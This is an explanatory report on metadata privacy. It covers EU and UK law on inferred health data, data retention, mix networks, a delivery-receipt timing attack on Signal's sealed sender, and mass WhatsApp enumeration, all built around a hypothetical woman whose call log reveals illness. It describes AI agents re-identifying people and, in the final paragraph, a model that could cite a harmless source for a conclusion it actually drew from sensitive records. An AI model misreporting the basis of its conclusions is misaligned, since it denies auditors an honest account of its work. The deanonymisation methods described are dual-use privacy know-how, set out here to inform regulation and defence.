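The CJEU has somewhat changed its position on whether analysis and opinions about a person are personal data. In *YS* (2014), it held that a legal analysis in an asylum seeker's file was not itself personal data, although the facts it contained about the person were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an accountancy trainee's exam script were personal data, reasoning that the term covers opinions and assessments if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

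The note about Laura fits *Nowak* better because it names her, describes her health and could affect how a company treats her. A general rule that repeated calls to cancer clinics suggest cancer would not be personal data, because it is not about a particular person. If the model wrote that Laura's mother was ill, that would also be the mother's personal data, even if she had never been a customer.

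### Sensitive facts revealed indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. A company cannot use such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In Case C-184/20 (2022), the CJEU considered whether the rules on sensitive data cover facts that someone has to deduce. Lithuania required certain people who worked with public money to declare their private interests, and published the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. A reader could usually work out the couple's sexual orientation from the name, even though it was not stated. The court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

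The Court went further in a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves and not for someone else. Laura's calls raise the same uncertainty, since she was calling about her mother. The company's note that Laura probably has cancer is therefore almost certainly health data, and the company needs an exception to create it.

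It is less clear whether her call log was health data before the model processed it. A reader can deduce illness from a clinic's number as easily as sexual orientation from a partner's name. But if the possibility of such a deduction is enough, most phone bills are health data, and companies would need a special exception just to send them out. The CJEU has not said where the limit lies. The most workable rule is probably to treat a record as health data once a company sets out to infer illness from it or gives it to someone likely to do so, although the Court's reasoning does not depend on intention.

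### When the log has a code instead of a name

If the phone company replaces Laura's name and number with a code and sends the log to a research firm, the coded log can be personal data for the phone company but not for the firm (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

That case began with the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. The CJEU held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments.

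Laura's phone company would likewise have to tell her about the research firm. Whether the firm has obligations of its own depends on what it could do with the log. Creţu and colleagues' attack recognised phone users by their calling habits, but it needed a separate week of the target's calls. A firm without such records could not run the attack, though one that also buys data from brokers might.

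Better models could therefore bring more data under the GDPR without any change to its text. Under the regulation, whether identification is reasonably likely depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. When an agent can name a person for a few dollars, as Thees and colleagues' agent did from location traces, a firm will find it harder to argue that identification is too expensive to be reasonably likely.

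### What if the inference is wrong?

The CJEU said in *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about Meta's use of data on people's visits to other websites, that the extra protection for sensitive data applies even if the inference is false. If Laura's phone company wrongly inferred that she was ill, it could not defend itself by pointing out that she is healthy.

Inferences are harder to correct when they are stated as probabilities. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. If Laura Webb does not have breast cancer, a record saying she has it is wrong, but a record saying she is 70% likely to have it may not be. If 70 of every 100 people with her score are ill, the score is well calibrated, and she is one of the other 30. She could reasonably argue that a company should not keep a score that misleads its readers about her. The company could answer that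 it accurately recorded the model's estimate. Partly because of this problem, some scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences.

Laura would first have to find out that the score exists. She can ask for her data, and the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to a real explanation of how the system used their data. But to correct the score, she might have to disclose her own or her mother's medical history to a company that should never have tried to infer either.

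The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a life insurer relied heavily on the score to refuse someone cover, the company that ran the model could not avoid responsibility just because an employee of the insurer signed the refusal.

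Compensation is less certain. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data, so that parties could target their advertising. One man was offended that it had linked him to a particular party, and claimed €1,000. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation and that a claimant must show damage, though the damage need not be serious. Laura would have a much stronger claim if the insurer had refused her than if nobody had read the note.

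A separate EU directive requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, so a file should not record a model's guess that Laura is ill as an established fact. The directive does not specify how to label a probability from a model, and an officer who receives a neatly written profile may overlook any label.

### Proposals to change EU law

The EU has had no common data retention law since 2014. The European Commission (2025) has been considering a new one and says that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. It planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026. But in July, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reported that the results were still unpublished and that a proposal looked less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

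National governments mostly want companies to keep data for about a year. Many resist the CJEU's requirement that retention be targeted, and would prefer to vary the rules by type of data and control access more tightly. The evidence that retention helps is limited. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2020 study in which police could not say reliably how often such data had decided a case. A 2026 study of eleven countries found that crime fell a year or more after retention began, apparently because people felt watched and not because the police caught more offenders. If so, retention reduces crime through much the same effect on behaviour that worried the CJEU in 2014.

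Germany is considering its own data retention law without waiting for EU legislation. Nicolas (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, reports that a bill introduced in June would require internet providers to store for three months which customer had which IP address. The bill was still before parliament on 16 November, when Piratenpartei Deutschland, in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), urged members to reject it. A list matching customers to addresses combines two categories of data that the CJEU wants kept apart, so whether the bill meets the court's requirements depends largely on how providers store the list.

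The other proposal concerns the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would have established that data is not necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would considerably narrow the definition, although the proposal's supporters could point to the similar approach in *EDPS v SRB*.

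The member states rejected the change. Their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the position would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people would have a right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. Until they do, the research firm with Laura's coded log has to apply the test from *EDPS v SRB*.

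### Inference and secrecy in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has left the EU but still belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), that court examined bulk interception by British intelligence agencies. The government had argued that collecting communications data was less intrusive than collecting content, but the court was not persuaded that this was necessarily so. A message may be encrypted or trivial, while large amounts of data about messages can reveal someone's contacts, movements and browsing.

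The judges found that the British system had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. But they accepted bulk interception in principle and did not require identical rules for content and communications data. They held that collecting metadata is not "necessarily" less intrusive than collecting content. A call to a cancer clinic can reveal more than a chat about the weather, but the judges did not say that metadata is usually as revealing as content.

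The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which replaced the system that the court examined, requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant. The Act also defines content as anything that reveals a communication's meaning, but disregards "any meaning arising from the fact of the communication", which settles a question that remains open in the United States. A call to a cancer clinic therefore remains communications data even if a model correctly infers why Laura called.

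How British agencies analyse such data is mostly secret. Privacy International's report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (3 November 2026) concludes that the agencies are probably using AI for summaries, translation, profiling and more. Privacy International acknowledges relying on "limited public information, and assumptions based on other countries use-cases" and on what AI tools can do. The report and Privacy International's article of the same name mix documented facts with inferences.

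| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Agencies use AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data | A 2024 statement by the heads of the CIA and MI6 |
| Amazon Web Services hosts data for British agencies | A 2021 report in the *Financial Times* |
| A national security investment fund received another £330 million | A government announcement in 2025, which may cover some AI |
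| AI "can likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify targets | Inference from foreign examples and available tools |
| Most agencies elsewhere also use AI with few limits | Privacy International's suspicion |

The inferences are plausible, since agencies with large archives and AI contracts have good reason to combine the two. But none of the documented items shows a British agency using a language model to analyse call records, or how accurate the results would be. Privacy International's legal arguments are better supported: that agencies can be exempt from parts of data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. If an agency wrongly recorded that Laura had cancer, she would probably never learn of it, so a right to correct the record would be of little use to her.

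## Which limits on collection, inference and use would reduce exposure?

Some limits apply when a system creates a record, when a company stores or shares it, or when somebody analyses it. A right to correct a record helps only later, after someone has drawn an inference.

| Limit | What it can stop | Main cost | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create less metadata | Compiling a contact log, even by the service itself | Delay, complexity, harder abuse control | Patterns across many messages |
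| Keep or join less | Searches of old archives, combined profiles | Lost evidence of past crimes and fraud | Copies already made, public directories |
| Restrict use | Advertising, credit scoring and resale | Lost revenue and some useful services | Misuse under a permitted purpose |
| Restrict inference | Sensitive guesses and decisions based on them | Testing, and some useful predictions | Inferences that nobody discloses |

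### Hiding who writes to whom

Chaum's *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981) proposed a way to hide who is emailing whom as well as what they write. In a mix network, each message passes through several servers, called mixes. The sender wraps the message in one layer of encryption per mix, and each mix removes a layer, so the message looks different when it leaves. *OmniSphinx* (2026) explains that each mix also delays and reorders messages, either by holding each one for a random time or by waiting until enough have arrived.

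Suppose Laura Webb and 99 other people each send one message of the same size to a mix, a server that waits for all 100, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them out in random order. Someone watching every cable can see that Laura sent a message and that her brother received one, but the chance that his came from her is 1%. If the messages pass through several mixes, one honest operator is enough to hide who wrote to whom, because the dishonest operators can reveal only their own shuffles.

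Large networks split traffic among many mix servers, which weakens the protection. According to *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026), a message then mixes only with others that reach the same server in the same round. More rounds improve mixing but delay delivery.

Delay has always been the main drawback of networks that hide metadata. *Are we collaborative yet?* (Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch, 2026) reports that Mixmaster, an early mix network for email, had a median delay of 2.7 hours, while a recent design called Karaoke takes about 7 seconds. Tor takes less than a second, but it does not protect against someone who can watch the whole network. In the paper's experiment, people answered quiz questions with a simulated partner, and each saw the other's typing after a delay. Average delays of one and four seconds were tolerable, seven caused some difficulty, and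 ten made the task unpleasant. The task was unusually sensitive to delay, so people could probably accept longer waits when texting.

Mixing also protects a single message better than a long correspondence. *LLMix* (Mavroudis and Elahi, 2025) trained a language-model architecture from scratch on simulated mix traffic instead of text. The simulation had 100 users and a mix that released messages in batches of 100. The model had to decide which of two suspects was regularly writing to a given person, so a random guess would be right half the time.

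| Messages from the regular sender | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| About 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 11 | 88% |
| 21 | 96% |

The other senders change from batch to batch, but the regular sender keeps reappearing. A standard measure of anonymity barely reflected this. It stayed equivalent to about 57 equally likely senders per message, however many messages the observer had seen. The attacker started with only two suspects, and picking one sender out of 100 would be harder.

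### Signal's sealed sender

The messaging app Signal uses a faster method that hides the sender's name, but not the recipient's, from its own servers. *Technology preview* (jlund, 2018), the company's announcement of the feature, compares it to posting a letter without a return address. The sender's app puts a short-lived identity certificate inside the encrypted envelope, and the recipient's app checks the certificate.

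This makes spam harder to control, because the server cannot limit how much someone sends without knowing who they are. Signal therefore requires a delivery token, a code that users normally share only with their contacts. Signal acknowledged in the announcement that timing and network addresses could still reveal the sender.

Signal also keeps very few records. Signal (2026) published a subpoena for 37 phone numbers, limited to when each account was created and when it last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had no records from the relevant period for another 24. It supplied the dates for the remaining six. A company cannot hand over a contact log it never made, but a court or an intruder might still try to make its servers start recording.

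### Finding the sender from delivery times

*Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) showed what such a server could learn from delivery receipts. When a message reaches someone's phone, the phone automatically returns a receipt to the sender, usually within two seconds, and Signal users cannot turn this off. The server sees who receives the receipt but not who sent it.

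To find out who writes to Laura's brother, the server gives a point to everyone who receives something just after he does. It then picks a random moment and takes a point from everyone who receives something in an equally long window. This removes people who simply receive a lot of messages.

| Window | People who receive something | Points |
|---|---|---|
| After the brother's first message | Laura, Ravi | +1 each |
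| Random | Ravi, Sofia | −1 each |
| After his second message | Laura, Omar | +1 each |
| Random | Omar, Jun | −1 each |

Laura now has two points, Ravi and Omar have none, and Sofia and Jun have minus one. If Laura's chance of receiving something is *t* in the first kind of window and *r* in a random one, her expected score after *n* pairs of windows is *n*(*t* − *r*). Everyone unconnected to her brother has an expected score of zero.

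Martiny and colleagues proved that Laura outranks all the unconnected users with a probability of at least

1 − *m*/*c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *c* = exp((*t* − *r*)²/4)

and *m* is the number of users. In the best case for the attacker (*t* − *r* = 1), a million users and 68 pairs of windows guarantee 95%. Doubling the number of users adds only about three pairs, so a bigger crowd offers little protection.

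In simulations, the attack needed far less data than the amount the formula guarantees to be enough. With a million users and only one person writing to the target, it identified the sender within five messages. With six people writing, it took about 30 messages. Delaying receipts by an hour, which would make them nearly useless, raised the number for one sender to about 60 messages in a simulation with half a million users.

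Martiny and colleagues had no real Signal traffic and did not suggest that anyone was using the attack. The attack assumes that the server records deliveries as they happen, so it could not reconstruct contacts from before recording began. *Poster* (2023) extends the method to group chats.

Outsiders can exploit receipts too. *Careless Whisper* (2024) found that someone could repeatedly trigger receipts from a WhatsApp or Signal user's phone without the user seeing anything, and use them to profile the user's activity. The attacker did not have to be among the user's contacts.

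One fix for the attack on sealed sender is a temporary mailbox. Laura's app would open an anonymous mailbox and put its address inside her first sealed message, so her brother's replies and receipts would go there instead of to her account. Martiny and colleagues estimated that the cryptography needed to stop people from opening mailboxes in bulk would cost about $40 a month for ten million new mailboxes a day.

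Complexity may be the larger drawback. Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026), in *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, found that errors in sealed sender on Android let a malicious server insert forged messages into conversations undetected. The flaw had apparently existed since 2018, and Signal fixed it eight days after learning of it. Thiemt, Rösler and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Anonymity Wrapper for Messaging Protocols*, propose a replacement for sealed sender that shrinks a short message from 441 bytes to 114 but requires more storage on the recipient's side. Signal is considering this replacement, which hides identifiers attached to messages but would not by itself defeat an attack based on timing.

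### 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts

A service can expose a lot even if nobody learns who talks to whom. WhatsApp lets users upload their address book to see which contacts have accounts. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) used this feature to check nearly every plausible mobile number in the world.

Researchers generated 63 billion candidate phone numbers and tested more than 100 million an hour from one university server. At that speed, checking the whole list would take less than four weeks. They found 3.5 billion accounts. About 57% had a public profile picture and 29% had public "about" text, where some people mentioned their religion, politics, sexuality or drug use.

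Those texts and pictures are closer to content than to metadata, and people had chosen to display them or left them public. Less obviously, counters in the public encryption keys revealed whether a phone ran Android or Apple's system, and roughly how old many of the Android phones were. Merely having an account can also be dangerous. The researchers found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million in Myanmar, and WhatsApp was banned in both countries.

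This information doesn't show who contacted whom, but it makes a contact log easier to interpret. Gegenhuber and colleagues downloaded 77 million pictures from numbers with the +1 country code, which includes the United States, and software detected a face in about two-thirds of a sample. With such a collection, an analyst could attach faces to many of the numbers in a call log. The researchers deleted their data before publishing.

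### Keeping less and keeping it apart

A retention limit works best against searches of the distant past. If AT&T had deleted call records after a year, police could not have used Hemisphere to search calls going back to 1987. But even a short limit leaves enough data to identify someone's partner, because that can take only a few days of calls. Police also lose evidence if a crime comes to light after the records are deleted.

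Deleting data does not delete copies of it, and phone numbers stay useful for years. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that about half of the nearly 500 million numbers in a Facebook leak published in 2021 still had active WhatsApp accounts.

Storing names and call logs in separate databases can stop an employee or intruder who gets into one from reading the other, though anyone with the call logs can still identify many of the dialled numbers from public directories.

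Removing identifiers often fails for a similar reason. A company may replace each phone number with a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can directly reverse. But an attacker can hash all 63 billion plausible numbers and look for matches, which would take about a minute at a billion hashes a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation or using random codes prevents this attack, though Creţu and colleagues could still recognise people by their calling habits.

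People can also reduce what others can join to their records. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) used invented companies to test replacing precise public statements with vaguer but true ones. For example, a firm might write that it has "a large European customer" instead of naming the customer. This prevented four language models from inferring any fact that depended on a single source, and it required 40% less editing than deletion. Laura could make her own posts vaguer, but she cannot edit her phone company's log or her mother's pharmacy file.

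### Allowing only listed uses

Landau and Vargas Leon would let companies collect metadata but use it only for purposes on a fixed list. The same rule would cover telemetry, the measurements that devices send about their own operation and use, such as motion sensor readings. It would apply to internet providers, apps, platforms and makers of operating systems.

Five of the purposes concern running a service: delivering and displaying content, keeping systems working, investigating fraud, maintaining security, and planning capacity. The other two allow only aggregated data. One covers people's movements during a declared public health emergency, for no more than a week. The other covers public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest.

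They reject consent as an alternative because nobody could make the decisions it requires. The average American used 46 apps a month in early 2021, and some apps take readings several times a minute. A company may also invent a new use for the data years later. In one example, a couple turn off location tracking for a private evening, but their phones' motion sensors still reveal that they shared a car and walked into the same building.

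Landau and Vargas Leon concede that their proposal is slightly paternalistic, and compare it to requiring seat belts. Advertisers could still use information that people knowingly provide, such as search terms. The proposal would prevent lenders from scoring applicants by their calling patterns, even if such scoring would benefit some people without a credit history. It may face a constitutional challenge, since in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Landau and Vargas Leon reply that Vermont singled out particular speakers and messages, while their proposal applies regardless of viewpoint.

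The rule would probably stop AT&T from selling its analysts' time to ICE, because such sales are not on the list. It would not stop police from getting records with a valid order.

### What fraud teams, rescuers and police need

Fraud investigators often need individual records. AT&T caught fraud by learning how legitimate and illegitimate callers behave, which it could not have done from totals alone. Similarly, WhatsApp's security defence against mass lookups depends on a new piece of metadata, an estimate of how many different accounts each user has queried.

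Emergency location is a harder case. In 1999, American regulators required carriers to locate emergency callers to within about 410 feet. According to Landau and Vargas Leon, the rule helped make GPS chips standard in phones, and apps later used the same chips to track people. Yet their list does not mention locating an individual caller. A law based on their list should explicitly allow this and bar companies from reusing the location.

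Police sometimes have no substitute for contact records, as in Fitzgerald's comparison of phone bills. A use limit can make an exception for a court order, but a mix network cannot, because it protects a bomber's contacts as well as a whistleblower's. This is a serious drawback, but it also means that the protection does not depend on every future government obeying the rules.

### Limiting what companies may infer

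In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University proposed regulating the inferences companies draw about people. Their proposal covers inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, and unverifiable ones used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify using that kind of data, explain why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and show that the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

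Suppose a life insurer uses Laura's calls to estimate a 70% chance that she has breast cancer. Even if the estimate is well calibrated, it fails the first requirement, because calls to a clinic are an unacceptable basis for pricing insurance. Applying this requirement doesn't involve deciding whether a 70% estimate is "wrong" about a healthy woman. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and companies and regulators will often disagree.

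The reliability requirement also needs a proper baseline. Al Ameen separates a model's score into two parts:

accuracy = (share of answers the records support × share of those the model finds) + lucky guesses

In his test on invented companies, always giving the most common answer earned most of the best language model's score. An insurer should therefore have to show how much its method improves on guessing without the call records.

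European law treats many inferences about people's health as health data, even when they are false. This protects people before anyone makes a decision about them. But a company can avoid recording "cancer" by storing only a general risk score that rises after calls to a clinic. Regulators would have to test which data affect the score, because its name wouldn't show that it reflects health.

AI companies also set limits. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited profiling people and inferring their sensitive attributes. A company can enforce such a policy against customers who depend on its servers, but not against someone running an open model privately, as Radway and colleagues did with Llama. To enforce it, the company must also monitor what its customers ask, which creates another sensitive record.

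### Spotting misuse that looks like ordinary work

A prohibited inference can consist entirely of permitted steps. An analyst who is stalking a former partner may look up a number, list its contacts and check an address, just as a fraud analyst would. The wording of a request doesn't always reveal the problem either, since Ko and colleagues' agents sometimes linked records of the same person while answering a routine business question.

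Even conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed. Gegenhuber and colleagues queried WhatsApp for four months without disguising themselves, and nobody contacted them. In September 2024, they had warned WhatsApp's owner, Meta, about missing limits, and they sent further reports the next spring. WhatsApp's fixes took effect by October 2025.

A simple cap on queries would also have blocked people who repeatedly contact the same friends. WhatsApp's estimate counts only different accounts, and the company combines it with other signs of scraping. A phone company or police force could apply the same method to its analysts and AI agents. Someone who normally examines 20 people a month and suddenly examines 20,000 would stand out.

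Counting searches does not catch an analyst who is stalking someone, because the analyst needs only one person's records. An organisation could require a case number for every search and have an outsider check a random sample against the case files. If an analyst makes three improper searches and the outsider checks 5% of all searches, the chance of checking at least one improper search is about 14%. Analysts would risk being caught, but most misuse of this kind would still go undetected.

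An auditor reviewing an AI agent should examine the records the model opened and the queries it ran, because the model's explanation may be unreliable. In Al Ameen's test, language models supported their answers with quotations, but only 49% to 73% of those answers were correct. A model could similarly cite a harmless address file for a conclusion it drew from calls to a clinic.
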